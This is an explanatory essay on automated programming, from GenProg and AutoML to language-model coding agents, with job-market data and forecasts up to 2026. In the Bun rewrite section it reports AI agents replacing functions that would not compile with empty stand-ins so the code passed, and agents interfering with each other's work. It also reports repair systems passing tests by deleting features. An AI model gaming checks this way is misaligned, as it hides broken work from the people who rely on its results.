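Programmers spend much of their time fixing programs that already exist, and there a search can begin from something that is nearly right. GenProg, from the universities of Virginia and New Mexico, repaired programs by a rough imitation of evolution. Its users had to provide the program's source code, a set of tests that the program passed, and at least one test that it failed because of the bug. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe the procedure:

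1. Find the suspects. A statement that runs only during failing tests gets a weight of 1, a statement that runs during both failing and passing tests gets 0.1, and a statement that no test reaches gets 0.
2. Make 40 random patches. Each deletes a suspect statement, replaces it, or inserts another statement before it. Any new statement is a copy of one from elsewhere in the same program.
3. Try each patch on the failing tests and on a random tenth of the others. Keep the best patches, combine them in pairs and change them again.
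4. Stop when a patch passes every test, or after ten rounds or twelve hours.

GenProg worked by cutting and pasting existing code. The researchers tried it on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. It repaired 55 of them for $403 in rented computing time, or $7.32 per repair with the cost of the failures included. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average. The researchers cite an IBM estimate that a defect costs $25 if programmers catch it while coding, and far more later. Two programs, the web language PHP and the image library libtiff, accounted for 45 of the 55 repairs. In the other six, GenProg fixed only 10 of 37 bugs.

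The $7.32 also leaves out the expensive work of writing a test that specifies what the repair must achieve. GenProg started with such a test because the researchers chose bugs that developers had already fixed and used each program's latest tests, including those added after the faulty version. Someone with a new bug has to write the test first and check the patch afterwards. Le Goues and colleagues acknowledged both costs. They also quoted a lead engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, who thought the price "incredibly cheap" if it carried over to Mozilla's code but warned that a wrong fix could do lasting damage.

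Wrong fixes turned out to be the main problem. Suppose an online shop crashes whenever a customer enters a discount code, and the failing test checks only that the order goes through. Deleting the discount feature makes the test pass, and unless another test checks the price, the search will stop there and report a repair. Deletion is occasionally right, as when GenProg fixed a bug in the Python language by removing 17 lines of date handling that the human developers had also removed. But in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect. Most had been accepted without properly passing the tests, because the software that checked them had errors. Most of the patches amounted to deleting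 some function of the program, and some opened security holes. The researchers then built a system that could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the other three.

This makes the figure of 55 bugs in 105 much less impressive. It also exposes a weakness in any method that accepts whatever passes the tests, since a test suite covers only what somebody thought to check. Other tools of the time could produce tests automatically. *Computers will soon be able to fix themselves* (Haraldsson, Brownlee and Woodward, 2017) reports that Facebook's Sapienz needed 100 to 150 actions to find faults in Android apps, while other tools needed nearly 15,000. A tool like that can detect a crash without any information about what an app is for, but it could recognise a wrong discount only if someone supplied the right one.

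Haraldsson and colleagues built a repair system into a program that specialists at a rehabilitation centre in Reykjavik used to schedule treatment. The system used genetic improvement, which applies GenProg's kind of search to fix or speed up software already in use. During the day, the program recorded what users were doing when something went wrong. After the last user logged out, it generated tests from those records and tried small changes to its own code until the tests passed. A programmer found a list of suggested fixes the next morning.

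The system had about 200 users, and it fixed all 22 of the bugs it recorded. The article says the trial lasted four months, while *Fixing bugs in your sleep* (Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues, 2017) puts it at more than six. The system's success rate was far higher than GenProg's, but its task was narrower because it dealt only with bugs that raised an exception, meaning that the program ran into an operation it could not carry out. An appointment silently booked for the wrong day would not have triggered it. The researchers say that nobody found any other bugs by other means during the trial, which is reassuring about this program but is little evidence about larger ones.

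They did not expect such tools to end careers in computing, but they thought companies might cut back on "certain junior programming roles". One of them had recently co-founded a company to exploit the technology. This was an early version of the claim that newcomers would suffer first, and it followed from the tool's use on small, well-marked bugs, which are a common first assignment.

### Networks that design networks

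In 2017 Google announced AutoML (automated machine learning), which designed neural networks. It became known as "AI that writes AI", a name that suggests a broader ability to write any program, including a better version of itself.

Its users supplied labelled data, such as photographs with their correct descriptions, and its designers supplied a choice of layer types, sizes and connections. A controlling network proposed a design from these options. The computer then built and trained a network to that design and measured its accuracy on photographs not used in training. The controller used the score to adjust its next proposals. Other Google researchers got similar results by evolving a population of designs, much as GenProg evolved patches.

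This kind of search suits neural networks better than ordinary software. A network with one badly chosen layer may still classify most photographs correctly, so the search can use its score to find a nearly right design and improve it little by little. A payroll program with one wrong line may not run at all, or may underpay everyone. The search also took a lot of computation, because AutoML had to train each candidate before scoring it, whereas DeepCoder could check a candidate in a third of a microsecond. A blog post on *DeepCoder* (2017) called the automated design of image classifiers "a fairly constrained domain" compared with programming in general. AutoML took over only one part of the work of machine-learning specialists, who still had to collect the data and decide what the network should predict.

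### Plain requests and existing code

Before using any of these systems, someone had to express what they wanted as examples, tests or a score. That is easy for a column of grocery quantities, but for an online shop it means writing the complete specification, which Slashdot's programmers considered the hard part of their job. The painting problem came with a description in plain English, but DeepCoder could not use it, so a person had to read it and prepare the lists of prices and the correct answers.

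The systems could not make much use of existing software either. Flash Fill and DeepCoder worked only in their own small languages, so neither could add a feature to a company's billing system. GenProg could edit a program of 2.8 million lines, but only by deleting statements or copying them elsewhere in the program, and it learned nothing from one repair that it could use in the next. Programmers had put a great deal of code online, much of it with English comments explaining what it did, but none of these systems learned from it.

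Balog and colleagues ended their DeepCoder paper by saying they were most interested in extending the system to use problem descriptions in natural language and models that had learned to generate source code. They told Nextgov that they also wanted it to handle complete programming languages and recognise good code on the web. Within a few years, large language models would do all of this by writing programs piece by piece, the method that had not worked for DeepCoder on programs longer than two steps.

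## Forecasts made in the 2010s, and software employment up to 2022

In September 2013, before language models could learn to program from existing code, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in their working paper *The Future of Employment* that big databases of code offered "the eventual prospect of algorithms that learn how to write programs" to specifications supplied by a person. They expected such algorithms to overtake human programmers eventually, partly because a computer can keep a whole program in its working memory and need not write code that people can read. They used this to help argue that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable". Yet a table in the same paper puts the probability of computerisation for application developers at 4.2%.

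### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

The scores came from a calculation in four steps, using O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations.

1. Frey and Osborne sat down with a group of machine-learning researchers and read the task descriptions of 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0. They chose only occupations they felt sure about. Bus drivers and cost estimators got a 1, lawyers and clergy a 0.
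2. They picked nine O*NET ratings to stand for three "bottlenecks", the kinds of work they thought machines would find hardest. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
3. A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier worked out how the ratings related to the labels. It gives each occupation a number f, and occupations with similar ratings get similar values. The probability of computerisation is then 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so an f of 0 means 50% and an f of −3 means about 5%. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 drifts towards 50%.
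4. They applied the result to all 702 occupations for which they had data, including the original 70. Because they regarded their own labels as fallible, the classifier could overrule them. Surveyors had a label of 1 and came out at 38%, while maids and housekeepers had a 0 and came out at 69%.

Occupations scoring above 70% made up 47% of US employment. Frey and Osborne described these jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", but did not estimate how many would actually be automated.

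They tested the classifier a hundred times by fitting it to half of the labels and using it to predict the other half. Given one job labelled automatable and one labelled safe, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the group had labelled jobs consistently, but not that the labels were right, since nobody had yet automated the jobs.

### A high risk in the text and a low one in the table

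| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Computer systems analysts | 0.65% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Information security analysts, web developers and network architects | 21% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |

None of these occupations was among the 70 with labels, so each score depends entirely on the nine ratings. None of the nine measures how much example code exists for an algorithm to learn from, or how easily a computer can test a program by running it, so Frey and Osborne's remarks about databases of code did not affect the scores. The scores did reflect how much originality and negotiation a job requires. Originality averaged 51 among low-risk occupations and 32 among high-risk ones, and negotiation averaged 44 and 30. Frey and Osborne attributed the low scores of science and engineering jobs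 to the creativity they demand, and developers presumably scored low for the same reason.

The wording of the labels had the same effect. A job got a 1 only if machines could do all of it, so a job that was nine-tenths automatable counted as safe. The text and the table are therefore partly compatible, since machines might do most of the coding while the occupation survives. But Frey and Osborne also thought it unlikely that highly creative occupations would be automated "in the next decades", which is hard to reconcile with "soon largely".

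The individual figures deserve little weight. The classifier rated systems developers three times as likely to be automated as applications developers, although the two jobs are so alike that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since merged them. The 48% for programmers is close to the 50% that the classifier gives when it has no relevant information, so it is better read as a sign of uncertainty than as a forecast that half of all programmers would lose their jobs.

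### When AI researchers expected machines to code

Three years later, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asking when 32 milestones would become feasible. In May and June 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 replied. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to.

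One milestone was to write short, efficient, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a textbook method of sorting a list. The system would receive only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort sorting lists. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening within 8.2 years, or by 2024. Another milestone was to learn to sort lists of numbers much larger than any the system had trained on, without hints about the method. This tests whether a machine can learn a procedure and doesn't require it to write code. The forecast gave it a 50% chance within 6.2 years, or by 2022.

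Individual researchers disagreed widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the 17 people in 2016 who named a year for even odds on the Python task gave answers ranging from one to 25 years away, with the middle half between five and fifteen. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives their median as ten years, or 2026. These forecasts were cautious for a program of perhaps a dozen lines.

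Levermore (2023) reviewed all 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached both the Python and the sorting milestones. The Python forecast was therefore too late by at least a year and a half, and the sorting forecast was about right. These are one person's judgements, and Levermore called some of them subjective, but few people would dispute that AI could write a quicksort by then.

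The researchers misjudged the order of events more than the pace. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine milestones to be met by that date, and counted ten. But coding and text generation were ahead of the forecasts, while robotics and game playing were behind. In 2016 the researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within 5.6 years, well before AI could write a quicksort. Levermore judged in 2023 that no robot could yet fold laundry that well. The Slashdot commenter who thought AI would walk and drive before it could program made much the same mistake.

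Grace and colleagues did not ask about software engineers' jobs. The nearest occupation on their list was AI researcher, and respondents who named a year gave a median of 50 years until there was an even chance of automating it. Yet in AI Impacts' results, the median for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was only 40 years. Since AI research consists of tasks, machines can't do every task before they can do AI research. People seem to give later dates when they think about a whole job than when they think about its tasks.

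A much larger survey in late 2023, after ChatGPT's release, found the same pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers gave AI at least even odds of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. But when asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more of them named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers) than in any other field, followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). The category includes mathematicians, and respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have put computing in their minds. Even so, they believed both that AI would soon build software and that computing jobs would outlast most others, a combination also found in Frey and Osborne's text and table.

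The Oak Ridge forecast that machines will write most of their own code by 2040 avoids this problem because it concerns only the code. Billings and colleagues argued that the main components already existed in 2017. They pointed to DeepCoder and AutoML, to tools that generate a program's data structures and user interface from a diagram-like model, and to editors that complete a programmer's lines. They also expected people to adopt machine-written code quickly. New programming languages for scientists had mostly failed because scientists had to learn and install them, whereas someone who asks a machine for code has nothing to learn. That argument has held up well. Their list of components has held up less well, though most programmers did first use language models in a form close to autocomplete. Their comparison with self-driving cars was too optimistic, since they expected those cars to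 be common within a couple of years.

| Forecast | Expected date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns to sort lists far longer than its training examples | 2022 | Met by February 2023, about on time |
| AI writes Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Met by February 2023, early |
| Machines write most code | 2040 | Pending overall, but early at some firms |
| AI can do an AI researcher's whole job better and more cheaply | 2066 | Pending |

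### Developers and programmers, 2012 to 2022

The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast how many people would work in software, which none of these researchers did. Its projections for 2012 to 2022 are a convenient test because they came out a few months after Frey and Osborne's paper and end in the year of ChatGPT's release. Frey and Osborne noted that the bureau assumes normal technological progress and no breakthroughs.

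| Occupation | Jobs in 2012 | Projected for 2022 | Actual jobs in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,018,000 | 1,241,000 | 1,595,000 |
| Computer programmers | 344,000 | 372,000 | 147,000 |
| Both together | 1,362,000 | 1,613,000 | 1,742,000 |

The bureau expected developer jobs to grow by 22% and programmer jobs by 8%. Instead, developer jobs grew by 57% and programmer jobs fell by 57%. The two errors partly cancelled out, so combined employment grew by 28% instead of the projected 18%. The 2022 total excludes about 200,000 software testers, whom the bureau now usually groups with developers.

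The college dean who doubted in 2017 that the world would need as many coders after 2020 was therefore wrong about software workers overall, at least in the United States, but right about programmers in the bureau's narrower sense.

AI can hardly have caused the programmers' decline, since the decade's program-writing software could produce only very small programs or patches. The bureau attributed the decline to offshoring, because people can program from anywhere and companies sometimes hire programmers in countries with lower wages. *The Future of Employment* cites a study by the economist Alan Blinder, who reasoned that a job is hard to send abroad if someone must do it in a particular place or deal with people face to face. Writing code from a finished design requires neither, so programmers' jobs are easier to move abroad than those of developers, who have to find out what a customer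 wants.

The other explanation is relabelling, since a programmer whose title changes to developer is counted in a different row of the table. Developer jobs exceeded the projection by 354,000 and programmer jobs fell short of it by 225,000, so the two gaps could include many relabelled jobs.

It is hard to say how much each contributed. US job statistics don't distinguish between a job that moved to India and one that an employer abolished, and they don't track workers whose titles change. But the household survey that Crane and Soto used implies that there were about 460,000 programmers in 2022, roughly three times as many as the bureau counted from employers' reports. That gap of more than 300,000 is larger than the loss of 197,000 programmer jobs since 2012, so differences in labelling are large enough to account for the whole decline. This doesn't prove that they did, but it makes relabelling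 at least as plausible a main cause as offshoring.

Relabelling can't explain the growth in software work as a whole. Even if every lost programmer job had been relabelled as a developer job, that would account for only about a third of the 577,000 developer jobs that employers added.

Programmer jobs shrank by about 8% a year between 2012 and 2022. If that rate had continued, there would have been 124,000 of them in 2024, close to the 121,200 the bureau counted. The fall in this one occupation after ChatGPT's release is therefore weak evidence that AI was responsible.

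### How the 2013 scores performed

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in US employment between 2019 and 2024 for the 70 occupations they could match. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the median occupation in each group.

| Risk in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in employment | Middle occupation |
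|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% |

On average the low-risk jobs did best, as their scores would suggest. Moderate-risk jobs did worse than high-risk ones because of a single occupation, fashion models, which had a score of 98% and grew by 131%. The averages give every occupation the same weight, no matter how few people work in it. Without fashion models, the high-risk group also falls by about 6%. The low-risk group's lead is fragile too, because half of its sixteen occupations shrank. The pandemic also fell within these years, and Broady and colleagues say their comparison doesn't show that automation caused any of the changes.

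The averages also reveal little about software, because the matched sample includes no software developers, programmers or web developers. Broady and colleagues took their occupations from lists of the jobs where Microsoft's AI assistant was most and least applicable. A group average is a poor substitute for data on the missing jobs, because occupations with similar scores can fare very differently. Mathematicians (4.7%) and prosthodontists, the dentists who fit crowns and dentures (5.5%), had almost the same scores as applications developers, but employment of mathematicians fell by 16% while employment of prosthodontists rose by 55%. Even if programmers had been added to the moderate-risk group, they would have been one of nineteen occupations, and their decline would still have mixed lost jobs with changed titles.

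For software, the bureau's employment counts are a better test, and by 2022 they matched the order of Frey and Osborne's scores. Programmers, whom they rated as the riskier occupation, had lost more than half their jobs, while developers had prospered. But the scores may have been right for the wrong reason. Employers can more easily specify and reassign work that requires little originality or negotiation, and in that decade they were more likely to give it to a contractor abroad or a developer in the same company than to a machine. The developers' low scores also assumed that computers would remain unable to do creative work, but Broady and colleagues now list programming among the creative tasks at which AI is particularly strong.

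## How language models came to write most code at some firms, 2020–2026

The systems of the 2010s had to search for a program among billions of candidates. A large language model writes one directly, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The number of possible programs still grows exponentially with length, but a good model puts nearly all the probability on a few sensible continuations, so the software rarely picks any others. Writing programs piece by piece had worked poorly in the DeepCoder experiments, but it began to work once models learned from huge amounts of human code and then from the results of running their own. Engineers later connected the models to tools for editing files and running programs.

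### Learning from public code, then from tests

In the first stage of training, which needs no tests, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and a computer adjusts the model's weights to make the right token more probable. To predict code well, the model has to learn the grammar of programming languages, the names of common functions and the usual solutions to familiar problems. Public code also comes with comments, manuals and bug reports in English, so the model learns which descriptions go with which programs. Users could therefore ask for a program in plain English instead of supplying examples or a score.

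GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write simple programs from English descriptions, although OpenAI had not built it for that. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained smaller models of the same family on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They called the result Codex. A version of it powered GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests the next lines while a programmer types.

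A model that predicts typical code also predicts typical mistakes. Reinforcement learning reduces them by rewarding code that works. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and a computer runs the tests on each. Two pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, training makes the tokens of the passing solutions more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and those of the failing solutions less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is why training on public code has to come first.

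Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, learned largely through this kind of training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress accelerated around the time these models arrived, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics.

### One bug fix, step by step

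A language model by itself only produces text. A coding agent adds an ordinary program, which engineers call a harness, to carry out the commands that the model writes and return the output. Suppose a shop's owner complains that the March sales report leaves out orders from 31 March. A run might go like this:

1. The harness gives the model the complaint, a list of the project's files and the commands it may use, such as search, edit and run.
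2. The model writes a command to search for "sales report", and the harness returns three files. In one of them, a line keeps only the orders placed before the report's end date. The program stores that date as midnight at the start of 31 March, so the line drops everything sold that day.
3. The model writes a test: an order from 3 p.m. on 31 March must appear in the report. The test fails, which confirms the cause.
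4. The model changes "before" to "no later than". The test still fails, because 3 p.m. is later than midnight.
5. The failure message shows both times. The model changes the line to keep every order placed before the start of the next day, and the test passes.
6. The harness runs all the project's other tests, and one for the weekly report fails. That report had been compensating for the old bug by adding a day of its own. The model removes the extra day, and everything passes.
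7. The agent submits the change with a short explanation, and an engineer decides whether to accept it.

The repair system GenProg made random changes and ignored why a test had failed, whereas the agent used the reason for its first failure in its second attempt. The agent also wrote the missing test, which GenProg's users would have had to supply. This saves a lot of work, but if the model misreads the complaint, it will write a test for the wrong behaviour and then make the program pass it.

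### From single functions to real bug reports

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that they wrote by hand to keep the solutions out of the training data. Each problem gave the name of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model had to write the rest. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved about 70% at least once.

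The measure behind these figures is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Making only k attempts would give a noisy estimate, so the researchers made a larger number n, counted the c attempts that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain nothing but failures. Say that 2 attempts out of 10 pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For k = 3 there are 120 ways to choose three attempts and 56 ways to choose three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

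A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can pick out the attempt that works. HumanEval has tests for this, but a programmer who wants a new function often has none yet. Another version of Codex, with extra training on self-contained functions, solved 77.5% of the problems when one correct attempt out of 100 was enough. It solved 44.5% when the researchers submitted only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability.

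AlphaCode, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, used many more attempts and, unlike DeepCoder, worked from a problem's English text. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) had it write up to a million programs for each problem from programming competitions. They ran these on the few sample cases in the problem's text, which eliminated about 99%. They then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted at most ten. In simulated entries to ten contests, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3% of competitors.

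Contest problems are short and fully specified. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on work closer to a software engineer's job, using 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from twelve Python projects. A model received the report or request along with the project's code, and had to write a patch that passed the tests the original developers had written for their own fix. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

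These models had to write a patch without running anything. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo commands for searching, editing and running code. It solved 12.5% of the problems, up from 1.3% when it had to answer in one go. Both results used the same model, so the whole improvement came from the agent's loop.

Scores then rose quickly. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread, put the best result at about 64% in spring 2025 and 75% that August. Those scores are for a set of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness, so they are not strictly comparable with Claude 2's. Even so, in two years models went from solving almost none of the problems to solving most of them.

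Harder tests now require agents to write whole programs. In MirrorCode, an agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Models from the spring of 2026 recreated 17 of 25 programs perfectly in at least one run and scored over 99% on four more. Recreating one of the programs cost between $100 and $400.

### Time horizons of up to 27 hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time the task takes. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives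 it a 50% chance of success. The agent usually works several times faster than a person would.

Time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and 3.6 months is about 110 days. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's figure, but the two endpoints come from different sets of tasks.

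The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the times people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If that held for the newest result of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

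Successive doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

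A 50% success rate also leaves out reliability. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but according to tdo its horizon at 80% was only 25 minutes. METR's curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, T is the 50% horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures give b ≈ 0.8. Extending the curve to 95% success gives a horizon of less than 4 minutes. This is only an extrapolation, since METR has too few short tasks to measure very high reliability, but it shows how far "can do a two-hour task" is from "can do two-hour tasks dependably". Trying again doesn't always help either. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

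METR's tasks are also tidier than a job, with clear instructions, automatic scoring and no need to know about past decisions or an existing body of code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It says agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result. In the November tests, METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

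AI companies' records of their own work give shorter horizons. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They fail on 75% of the complex coding tasks that involve the software for running OpenAI's models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that the best models of September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes.

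Part of Naam's gap may come from the comparison. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, and a company's records can include tasks that nobody could have done as stated. In the two OpenAI results, success falls only from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at two to four hours, which suggests that length isn't the main reason agents fail. Many short tasks also go wrong, and someone has to notice the failures. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

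### Two large rewrites

Agents have nevertheless completed some very large projects. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its 535,496 lines of code were in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to translate the whole program in 11 days into Rust, a language that rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and that much of the work used an unreleased Claude model.

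Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448 files, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One copy wrote each piece, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The code would not compile (turn into a runnable program) until the agents had fixed about 16,000 errors. They then fixed the failing tests.

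One of the bugs they caught involved a channel for passing data between programs. The new code called a library to close the channel, then immediately released the channel's memory. But the library closes channels a moment after it is called, so it would have used memory that was no longer reserved and then released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible. The copy of Claude that found the error had been given only the change and an instruction to assume it was wrong.

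Sumner also had to correct the agents. Early on, they interfered with one another's unfinished work until Sumner banned certain commands. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, they replaced some functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins, much as GenProg had passed its tests by deleting features. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

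Nobody read all of the new code. The change added more than a million lines, and reading them in 11 days would have meant reading 63 lines a minute, day and night. Sumner read samples, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and relied on Bun's tests, which make over a million separate checks. According to Bun, the port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and the new version corrected 128 old ones.

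GitHub's rewrite took longer and had more people behind it. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

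Sumner similarly estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, whereas the AI rewrite used $165,000 of computing at list prices. Rewrites by hand often take longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that the new one has to match. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for new features to accumulate.

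These projects suited agents unusually well. Bun's old code and tests formed an almost complete specification, which an agent building a new product doesn't have. The port is also an example of the argument from demand, because it didn't replace three engineers. Sumner wrote that Bun would never have paid for a year of work that brought users nothing new, and would have gone on fixing bugs one by one.

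### What executives predicted

Several technology executives made forecasts about coding after ChatGPT's release, some with dates that have now passed.

In July 2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, said in a podcast interview that there would be no programmers in five years, meaning by 2028. He also told investors that month that outsourced coders in India, up to mid-level, would be gone within a year or two. That forecast was wrong, since India's outsourcing companies still employed huge numbers of programmers in mid-2025.

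Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told a conference in Dubai in February 2024 that the industry's job was to make computers that nobody has to program. He said people would give instructions in their own language, and children would do better to study subjects such as biology or farming than coding. He gave no date for this change. People who cannot program can now get small working programs from a plain request, roughly as Huang described, but companies still employ professionals for large ones.

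In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and decide on the overall design, at least for a time.

| Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
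|---|---|---|
| Mostaque: many of India's outsourced coders gone | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Mostaque: no programmers | July 2028 | Pending |
| Huang: nobody has to program | None given | True of small programs |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, true of Anthropic by September 2026 |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Wrong for the industry |

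In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. A year later, Anthropic reported in its filing to sell shares to the public that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The filing is better evidence, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in such documents, but it doesn't establish when the share first passed 90%.

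Amodei's forecast was about code in general, though, and AI wrote far less than 90% of the industry's code when he made it. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained software to recognise AI-written functions in public Python projects, and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the functions that US programmers contributed in December 2024 and about 12% of those from China. Amodei was too optimistic about how fast other companies would adopt the tools, but AI was writing 90% of the code at one large software employer long before 2040, Oak Ridge's forecast date for AI writing most code.

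### What a share of code measures

The reported share of code written by AI depends on what a company counts. In June 2024 Google researchers reported that AI completed 50% of code characters. They divided the characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those and the characters programmers typed, excluding pasted code. In October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The two figures probably differ because Google measured them differently. Satya Nadella of Microsoft estimated in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Repositories also hold years of older code, so the same use of AI gives a lower share there than among new code.

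Anthropic's figure is for contributions in a single month. Headlines sometimes described it differently, as in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude". A company's code includes websites, billing systems and tests as well as its main product, and AI may write a different share of each.

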